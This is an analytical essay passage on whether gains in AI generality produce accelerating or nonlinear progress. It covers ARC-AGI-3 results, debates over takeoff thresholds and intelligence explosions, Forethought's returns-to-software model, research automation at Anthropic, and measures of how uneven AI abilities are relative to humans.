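Scores on some benchmarks have risen far more steeply than the index. ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March 2026, puts an AI system into a simple, unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

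The foundation reported a best score of 0.5% at launch, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. This series is closer than most to the evidence needed for the first premise, because it shows successive general systems handling a growing number of unfamiliar situations. It suggests that this kind of generality comes in degrees, with several intermediate cases in six months.

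The score's rise appears to accelerate sharply when measured in percentage points, but not in log-odds. The score rose by 30 percentage points in about four months and then by almost 33 in six weeks. In log-odds, the gains were 4.5 and 1.4, or about 1 a month in both periods. Three models from two companies are too few to establish any trend, and the log-odds of a score as low as 0.5% are very sensitive to small errors.

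Much of the climb may also come from the design of the test. *A benchmark is a sensor* observes that a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level but barely detects differences elsewhere. On such a test, scores stay near zero for years and then rise to the top within a few releases. The three models scored about 155, 162 and 166 on the ECI, a fairly ordinary rise. On the broad index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored only 6 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers could also have trained their models on similar games once they knew the format, which would raise scores on ARC-AGI-3 without much improving performance on other unfamiliar tasks.

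OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a second, more famous score for the model, 99.9%. That score comes from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move so that all companies' models are tested under the same conditions. The harness behind the 99.9% score lets the model keep its reasoning, much as a person would remember what they had just tried. Only the 62.7% score is comparable with the earlier scores.

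The same model went from failing on a large part of the test to an almost perfect score when the only change was access to its earlier reasoning. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, it beat the human standard for efficient play on 96% of the levels and used about half as many actions as people. One would expect such a jump on a task that needs several abilities at once. The lower score also understated what the model could do in normal use, where it may keep its earlier reasoning.

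The foundation said that the result does not prove AGI, because its puzzles are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of the world. Models may be worse at learning over a longer period. In July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it. The brief reported that AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience.

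Later results are also mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. That same month, Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, real tasks from its staff's work, according to its *Our latest work*. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, though two of them held the top places on its index.

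## Whether there is a threshold beyond which progress feeds itself

So far, people have driven AI progress by supplying more money, chips and ideas. The most ambitious version of the claim is that beyond some threshold, AI progress would itself produce what further progress needs. One candidate is a universality threshold, where a system becomes general enough to work out anything it doesn't already know. The other is the point where AI systems take over AI research and each generation designs a better one. Either would be a reason to expect later gains to be larger than earlier ones, which the convexity premise needs and scaling hasn't provided.

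### Chimpanzees, humans and the last gear

The case for a universality threshold starts with evolution. Humans and chimpanzees diverged just a few million years ago, but only humans build power stations. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that this "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence. A machine might become far more powerful "once the last gear is added". A clock missing one of its twenty gears doesn't keep time. If general intelligence is similar, developers could add components for years with little improvement, and then see an enormous improvement from the last one.

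The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that such a threshold is unlikely, because it is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already transform the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, since they are biologically close to humans but have had far less effect on the world.

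*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's explanation that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unmade for millions of years. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he argues they should find such changes early, while their systems are still weak. He isn't certain of this, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

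The human advantage may also have little to do with individual brains. AI Impacts suggests that it could come from group intelligence, through innovations such as language. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that other species pass on only genetic changes, and what each generation has learned is lost when it dies, while people also pass on what they know.

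Culture can turn a small improvement in ability into a large gain. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites experiments by Lewis and Laland which suggest that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the number of times it is likely to pass from one individual to the next. The average number of times is roughly 1/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct copy, so it rises from 10 to 20. A modest gain in memory or attention could therefore have made culture much more valuable to early humans. Language models already learn from an enormous written record, so they can't get that benefit a second time. But something similar might still happen if developers found a reliable way for models to keep and share what they learn on the job.

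*Continuing the takeoffs debate* also doubts that developers will avoid evolution's oversights. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Training also resembles evolution in that an automatic process settles the details of a network and may not produce the abilities its developers wanted. The post puts only very roughly 30% confidence in the idea that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement.

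### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis makes the more radical argument that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. His main analogy is Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory. A cheap phone has it, so it can compute anything a supercomputer can, only more slowly. A simple pocket calculator lacks it, and a faster one would still lack it.

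Ruthenis considers human thought universal in a similar way. People treat a mass of traders as "a market" and a long series of chess moves as "a strategy", and then reason about those objects by their own rules. He argues that with pen and paper, they can model any system. He also thinks every capable agent needs this ability, because the world is too large to fit in anyone's head and nobody knows in advance what kind of object the next problem will involve.

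Ruthenis thinks the language models of 2023 lacked it. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, though it has almost certainly never seen that variable. Ruthenis explains this as filling a slot in a ready-made procedure. In his view, a model with enough procedures can handle nearly any request, but it can't create new procedures. He expects AI to become much more capable once it can create them, perhaps after a delay, since *Homo sapiens* hunted and gathered for thousands of years before building cities.

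The first reply beneath his post uses the same analogy against his argument. Turing-completeness is a very low bar. A computer with a single instruction can meet it, and so can Rule 110, in which a row of cells changes according to one simple rule. If general intelligence is similar, neural networks may have crossed the threshold in the 1990s without anyone noticing. Turing-completeness also concerns what a system could do with unlimited time. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out every step of a weather forecast, but would finish too late for the forecast to be useful.

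Ruthenis answers that without a threshold, people would often see animals succeed by methods no human could understand, but that in fact people can always work out what an animal is doing. This observation fits a threshold, but it fits about equally well with a continuum on which humans are far ahead of other animals.

Recent results fit somewhat poorly with the all-or-nothing view. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games stood at about 30% for a time, and a property with no intermediate degrees doesn't obviously explain a partial score. Ruthenis could reply that the games resemble ones the models already knew, and he anticipates this problem with testing in his post. He would accept something like inventing a new field of science on the spot as proof, but he expects that only from a strongly superintelligent system, so his view is very hard to check before the event it predicts.

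One can also accept a yes-or-no threshold and reject the jump. A system's learned procedures might become steadily more general, and the system would become universal once they were general enough. The small networks trained on weighted sums behaved much like this, since their performance rose smoothly through the task-diversity threshold.

### One method or many

The returns to general intelligence may depend on how it works. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* compares two possibilities. If one compact method solves most real problems, improving it in one field improves it everywhere, and further investment keeps producing gains. If general intelligence is a collection of narrow methods, each new field needs its own work, so returns diminish much sooner and strongly superhuman systems might never be worth their cost.

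Some evidence from the brain suggests that intelligence is a collection of specialised parts. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition leaves people able to recognise faces but not objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. On the other hand, the visual area of people born blind takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests a flexible learning method beneath the specialised parts. The post describes its conclusions as exploratory. The mixed results on transfer between mathematics and other subjects also suggest that language models lie somewhere between a collection of specialised parts and a single flexible learning method.

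### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts measures a jump in technology by how many years of earlier progress it equals. When it reviewed the question, it had verified only about five jumps of more than roughly ten years, though it knew of several other likely ones. It found no argument strong enough to justify expecting AI to be an exception. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, for instance, developers would already be using as much as they could afford, so the gains would arrive gradually.

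*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes two exceptions to the usual pattern of gradual technological progress. Guns followed the usual pattern. Early ones were worse than crossbows, and the 15th-century arquebus did more damage but fired more slowly and less accurately. Aircraft arrived suddenly partly because few people were working on them, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a chain reaction doesn't happen at all until many pieces are in place. AI isn't short of effort or money, so a sudden jump would probably need a reason like the one behind nuclear weapons.

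### Insights that lead to further insights

A simple model shows how such a chain reaction could work in thought. Suppose each insight leads, on average, to k more. Counting the first insight, the total is then 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1.

| Further insights per insight (k) | Total insights | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
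| 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

If each step in generality raises k by the same amount, the total is a convex function of generality, as the convexity premise requires. The curve has no jumps below k = 1, but it becomes extremely steep as k approaches 1. When k is 0.999 the total is 1,000, and when k is 1.001 the total grows without limit. Generality plausibly raises k, because a system that works in many fields has more places to apply each insight than a chess program, which can apply its discoveries only to chess.

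Nobody has measured k for any system, or shown that it rises steadily with breadth. It would also fall over time if the easiest insights came first. Suppose k starts at 1.2, above the threshold of 1, and falls by 5% with each round of insights. The rounds grow until the fifth and then shrink, and the total comes to about 14 times the size of the first round, the same as with a constant k of 0.93. Crossing the threshold therefore matters a great deal only if k stays above 1 for a long time.

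### Machines that design machines

The second candidate for a threshold goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But his argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Whether a narrow system could do that depends on how many different skills the work takes.

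In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought the main question was how large each improvement would be. The philosopher David Chalmers had framed this as a "proportionality thesis", under which an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each increase is instead half as large as the one before, a first gain of 10 points leads to gains of 5, then 2.5, and the total gain stays below 20.

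The dispute is over what Yudkowsky called "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra thinking power a system gains by using its thinking power to improve itself. He illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago. The reactor's multiplication factor, k, was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, which makes it analogous to the k for insights. When the physicist Enrico Fermi's team pulled out the last stretch of a control rod in December 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the reaction began to double every two minutes.

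He described three possibilities for AI:

- Well below 1, self-improvement fizzles. If effort w yields only log(w), a system that invests 1,000 units gains 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the figure to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- Slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy, where people have reinvested for centuries and output has risen roughly exponentially.
- Far above 1, a system improves so quickly that it leaves people behind.

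Yudkowsky defends the third. He argues that humans have reinvested the gains from farming and science, but never in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could improve its own hardware and algorithms. He also admits that nobody understands thought well enough to do a calculation like Fermi's.

The reactor also shows that crossing a threshold doesn't determine how fast growth is. The reaction rate doubled only every two minutes because k stayed above 1 only with the help of the 0.6% of neutrons that appeared after a delay. If k had reached 1.0006 without them, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, building new chip factories would be a slow part of the loop and improving software a fast one.

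Even a very fast feedback loop can begin gradually. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that AI will speed up research a little before it can speed it up enormously. On this account, progress accelerates before AI reaches human level, and a sudden change would happen only if, for some further reason, self-improvement failed completely just below a certain ability.

### When acceleration sustains itself

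Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) turns the argument into a model that people can compare with data. The model assumes that AI systems do all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. "Software" covers everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. Doubling it means getting twice as much useful thinking from the same hardware, by running either more copies of the AI systems or better ones.

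The model's central quantity is the returns parameter, r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on software improves it fourfold. In symbols, software is proportional to Eʳ, where E is cumulative effort.

Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the improved software also does twice as much research per day, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

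| r | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Days for the next four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 61, 122, 243, 487 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 2 times | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 22, 15, 11, 8 |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 19, 12, 8, 5 |

When r is 3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than three months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but Forethought sees no reason for those limits to lie just above human level. Progress can also be fast at first when r is below 1. At 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold within the first year, roughly as fast as the best AI systems were already improving with the help of more chips and money.

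### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Algorithms in general have become about 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of people working on them has grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of roughly 4. Forethought takes the more specific estimates from Epoch AI.

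| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, where the 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. It raises its overall guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out some improvements made after the main training and most of the gains from entirely new abilities.

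All of this software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so the added computing power may have caused some of the progress. If it accounted for half the improvement in image recognition, the estimate of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, which would mean that progress slows down instead of accelerating. Each increase in hardware may also have made new, easy improvements possible, and these would run out if the hardware stayed the same.

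There are ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also find mistakes in an experiment before running it. After weighing these points, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and at the top it takes about 30% less time. The evidence doesn't show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

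Training time could also slow the loop, since the largest models take months to train. But developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model.

### The tasks that AI cannot yet do

Forethought's model begins only once AI can do every task in AI research. Until then, the tasks AI can't do limit the overall speed of research, as Amdahl's law describes. Generality matters more here than anywhere else in the argument, because even if a system excels at most of the work, research still has to wait for people to do the rest.

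In the example below, AI starts at human speed and becomes twice as fast with each doubling of software, while each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last (r is about 1.7). The columns differ only in the share of research tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can do.

| Doubling of software | Months, AI does 100% | Months, AI does 99% | Months, AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
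| 1st | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2nd | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| 3rd | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| 4th | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.43 |
| 5th | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.58 |
| 6th | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.95 |
| 7th | 0.36 | 0.58 | 2.60 |
| 8th | 0.27 | 0.61 | 3.66 |

At 100%, the doublings keep getting faster and would all fit into eight months. At 90%, progress accelerates for four doublings and then slows, because people still do the last tenth at their old pace. At 99%, the slowdown begins at the eighth doubling. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if breadth reaches 100%.

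This is probably the best case for a nonlinear gain from generality, but it holds only if the returns parameter is above 1 and nothing outside the system holds back progress the way a missing task would. Limited chips or slow training easily might. The system also needs breadth only within AI research, so it could do all of that work and still be unable to do an unrelated job such as repairing a boiler.

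The example also keeps coverage fixed, whereas faster research would presumably produce systems that can do more of the tasks. A lab at 90% might reach 99% before the slowdown. Running more copies doesn't by itself raise coverage, because if a system can't choose a good research question, a million copies of it can't either. Forethought expects that within a few years, the hardware that trains a leading model will be able to run millions of copies of it. But it adds that if each copy needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

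### Research automation in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an estimate of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models and need independent checking, but a change that large is unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the rating method.

Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which roughly fits Amdahl's law. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do at least half the work to double the pace. The comparison is loose, because people still supervise the work Claude leads, and Claude also helps with work that people lead. Two measurements aren't enough to predict how quickly Claude will come to lead the other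 three quarters, and the remaining tasks may well be the hardest.

Cunningham and colleagues also judged in 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough for progress to feed itself. Broader measures are consistent with this so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising in a straight line in September, although AI's share of the research had been growing for months. The straight line doesn't rule out feedback, since AI's help may have made up for ideas getting harder to find.

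METR's results suggest that the tasks AI cannot yet do involve judgement more than coding. If humans still have to choose what to study, that could slow the whole loop even after AI writes all the code and runs all the experiments.

An early sign of self-sustaining progress would be software efficiency doubling in less and less time while the number of chips and human researchers grows no faster than before. Outsiders can't easily see this, because companies keep many improvements private. Forethought recommends that companies measure their software progress continuously and report it to trusted third parties.

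## Whether the gains reach every ability

An AI system exceeds humans at everything only when the last of its abilities passes human level. Rapid progress in its other abilities brings that date closer only if it also speeds up progress in the last one.

The table gives invented figures for five abilities. Levels are in human standard deviations above or below the average adult. A top performer here is someone at least three standard deviations above average, which is about one adult in 740 if the ability follows a bell curve.

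| Ability | Level in 2026 | Gain per year | Passes the average adult | Passes a top performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1 | 1 | 2025 | 2028 |
| Programming | 0 | 1 | 2026 | 2029 |
| Computer use | −1 | 1 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Learning on the job | −2 | 0.5 | 2030 | 2036 |
| Physical skill | −3 | 0.25 | 2038 | 2050 |
| Average of the five | −1 | 0.75 | 2027 | 2031 |

The average reaches the top performer's level 19 years before physical skill does. If developers doubled the pace in mathematics, programming and computer use, the average would reach that level about two years sooner, but the last ability would still not reach it until 2050. Doubling the pace in physical skill alone would bring that final date forward to 2038. So the average could follow a steeply convex curve without changing when the last ability reaches the top performer's level, which is the date this premise is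 about.

The date also depends on which abilities are on the list. Removing physical skill moves the date from 2050 to 2036. Definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive tasks exclude physical skill, and a definition of superintelligence that requires "virtually all" tasks might allow it as an exception.

The more abilities AI must surpass humans in, the more likely it is that at least one will come late. If each of ten abilities has a 90% chance of passing human level by 2040, the chance that all of them do is 35% if they are independent and 90% if a single shared factor determines them all. The strong correlations between language models' test scores are evidence for a figure closer to 90%, but only for the kinds of ability those tests measure.

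### Which humans, under what conditions

A date for AI crossing human level means little unless we specify which people AI is compared with. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a human baseline should define who took part and how expert they were, and give people and machines matching tools and time. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that many baselines come from narrow groups, and try to calibrate tests to the world population instead.

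The time limit can change whether AI or humans score higher on a task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on AI research tasks from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are old by now, but the time limit could also change the result for newer models.

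Google DeepMind has proposed a fuller comparison in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, attention and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. The paper's published profiles are hypothetical. It also finds large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition, so the ability that improves most slowly may be one that nobody measures well.

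### An index of unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a number for how uneven a system's abilities are relative to the human pattern. For each task i, a tester first calculates

zᵢ = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

and replaces any value above 3 with 3 and any value below −3 with −3. The limit stops one enormous lead from dominating the result. The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of these values:

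J = √( (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

- N is the number of tasks.
- z̄ is the average of the z-values.

A system that is equally far above or below people on every task has an index of 0.

They illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, so its z-value is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8, or −1.02. The other test is AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for strong American school students.

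| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two values. It fell by about 0.6, which would mean the newer model is smoother, but replacing either test could make it rise instead.

The tests' ceilings also lowered the index. AIME has 15 questions, so a perfect score gives a z-value of only 2.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to that. A perfect score on the puzzles gives 1.57. Any model that approaches full marks on both will see its index fall towards 0.47, whatever its other abilities. The human groups also differ, since contest entrants are much better at mathematics than the average adult. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to show how the calculation works, and leave the measurement of real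 models to future research.

Whether a system exceeds humans at every ability depends more on its lowest value than on the spread. In this example the lowest value rose from −1.02 to 0.47, from below the human average to above it. Morris and colleagues likewise measure progress towards AGI by a system's "floor", the level it reaches across all its abilities, and use jaggedness as a companion measure.

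### Wider measurements

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, is much broader. It uses 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A language model rated, from 0 to 5, how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. An AI system's level on one of them is roughly the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time on questions that demand no more of any of the other 17.

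*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* combines the dimensions into ten groups and follows 21 language models over time. It found that the best scores rose in nearly straight lines in almost every group, and none had levelled off. Wherever a comparison was possible, models overtook roughly the top fifth of 13- to 14-year-old students between mid-2023 and mid-2024. The post concludes that even if the unevenness between abilities never shrinks, the weakest abilities are on course to pass the best humans.

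This is the best available evidence for the premise, though the post calls it mild evidence. The questions are text-only and the models had no tools, so the results don't cover physical skill, vision or long computer tasks. No question is rated above 5, so making a forecast about the best humans means extending the lines past the end of the scale.

The scoring can also make a model's weak abilities look stronger than they are. Suppose a question needs level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in biology, and a model fails it because it knows almost no biology. The method counts this as a failure in mathematics and ignores the question when it calculates the biology score.

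However, a model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with about 90% for people, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index as reported by TinyFish (2026), a software company's newsletter. The newsletter judges that the unevenness isn't obviously shrinking. Adding resources doesn't improve every ability, either. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies in which larger models did worse on certain benchmarks, and others in which more reasoning made answers less accurate.

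### Where people are still ahead

Physical skill is the clearest gap. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2026 AI Index as finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

Learning on the job is another. In July 2026, Epoch AI found that models seemed to struggle to improve at a complex board game by playing it. People also learn from far less material. According to Margondai and colleagues, children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that models can work out new rules within a session, but a new employee has to keep improving for months.

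Long-term memory was among GPT-5's most serious weaknesses on the ten-domain AGI score. That score still had no results for newer models in August 2026, so the weakness may have shrunk since.

On computer tasks, the result depends on how long the task is. OSWorld is a benchmark of mostly short desktop tasks. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 83.4 on it in June 2026, well above the human baseline of about 72. That baseline is fairly low because it comes from computer science students who didn't know the software.

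*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces the short tasks with complete professional workflows across several programs. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that the median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours and that the benchmark has two kinds of score. Partial accuracy gives credit for each finished part, while binary accuracy counts only tasks completed in full.

People seem to be ahead on long tasks of this kind. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports significant gaps between agents and people in a study from 27 November 2026, which tested agents on workflows across phones, computers and the web. Reliability is part of the problem. That month OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra had answered 62.5% of a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts (*OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, IBTimes UK,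 2026), so it got more than a third of them wrong at least once. Human analysts make mistakes too, and this result can't show who is ahead without a human score on the same questions.

AI is much stronger at software tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems completing projects of this kind that would take people months or years. Programs can generate and mark endless practice tasks in software, but a robot needs real time for each attempt at a physical task, and judgement exercised over a year can't be assessed quickly. If slow practice and feedback explain the weaker abilities, faster ways to practise, such as better simulations, could speed up their improvement considerably.

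A weak ability matters most in work that requires it. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey argues that an AI working on its own will do poorly at a sequence of tasks if it is bad at any one of them relative to humans. He expects people to respond by designing new sequences of only the tasks AI does well. Businesses could then get much of the benefit even if the gaps never close.

### How long it takes to cross the human range

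People differ greatly in ability, so AI can pass beginners at a task decades before it passes the world champion. AI Impacts (2020) collected data on the time between the two for several narrow tasks.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 50 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years |
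| Go | Beginner to better than any human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, where a beginner has about 800 points and the highest human rating by 2020 was 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level program to 1957, though its source for that is unreliable. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 was only one match, and no program had a higher rating than every human until 2006.

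ImageNet is the fast exception, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) points out that programs first needed over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, took the slow crossings of the human range as a reason to expect that general AI would take some time to get from doing a minimum-wage job to doing AI research. She also gave reasons it might go faster. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, while her very rough calculation for human brains suggested about 300 points per doubling in size. If general AI scaled more like brains, it would cross the human range sooner.

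Models have recently caught up with experts much faster on technical tests. When researchers built GPQA in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within roughly a year. Margondai and colleagues find that models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at least matching it in one or two years.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* puts human groups on the same scale as the models in Ho and colleagues' capability index. By its estimate, the best models passed the average human in December 2022, a skilled generalist in February 2024 and a domain expert in May 2025. If the trend continues, they will pass top performers in October 2027. Going from the average human to top performers would then take just under five years, a tenth of the time it took in chess. The choice of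 units can't explain the difference, because rescaling the scores doesn't change when a model passes a given person.

The choice of tests could explain some of this result. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly ones that people find easy and AI has found hard. With those included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. The remaining tests leave out many of the weaknesses that would delay AI from surpassing humans in every ability. Most human groups also had only two to four scores. A commenter objected that average humans and experts still have jobs, and the lab agreed that its labels apply only to closed, technical questions.

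The years 2025 and 2026 therefore don't fit the pattern from board games, at least for technical tests. But Grace also argued that overall performance need not change quickly if many skills pass through the human range at different times, and the faster crossings don't refute this. In the table of five abilities, mathematics takes three years to go from the average adult's level to the top performer's, while the full set takes 25 years, from 2025 to 2050. General models could shorten that period by improving many abilities at once, as long as the slow ones are among them.

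### Will the last gaps close?

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at or near human intelligence, at least counting large groups of AI systems working together. Current models already exceed people in many respects but aren't general enough to count as AGI, so the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks. More computing power also increases AI's advantages over brains, such as faster thinking, larger working memory and exact copying. If progress levels off, they expect limits on computing power or diminishing returns to determine where, neither of which has any special connection to human ability.

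Chess supports this. By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, almost 700 points above the highest human rating, and AI Impacts knew of no particular upper limit.

The argument is weaker for an ability that AI hasn't yet learned. Copying a robot that can't fold laundry doesn't teach any robot to do it. But once one robot learns, the others can copy the skill exactly, which no human apprentice can do. Digital advantages could therefore help AI pass human level very quickly once it gets close, even if they don't make that happen soon.

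Genewein and colleagues also set a high standard for superintelligence, partly because people keep getting more capable as their tools improve. Their fixed point of comparison is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A system could outperform every individual human and still fall short of that standard.

Morris and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *From AGI to ASI*, write that the frontier "is, and will likely remain, jagged". They acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AGI could instead direct its own learning and remove any relative weakness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect savant-like systems rather than machines that outperform people at virtually everything. Margondai and colleagues also expect people to keep advantages in long tasks, new kinds of problems, knowing when they are wrong, efficient learning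 and physical action, though they add that these advantages have been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. In 2023, humans scored 92% on GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people, while GPT-4 with tools scored 15%. AI agents have improved substantially since then.

An AI system could pass human level at every ability and still remain uneven. A system four standard deviations above the human average at its worst task and nine at its best would be extremely uneven, but better than nearly everyone at both. The jaggedness index would reduce both values to 3 and give the system a score of 0. People who expect jaggedness to last disagree with the premise only if they also expect some abilities to stay below human level. The argument that some will stay below it rests mostly on present weaknesses, and nobody has given a convincing reason why any particular weakness must be permanent.

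### Forecasts with different finish lines

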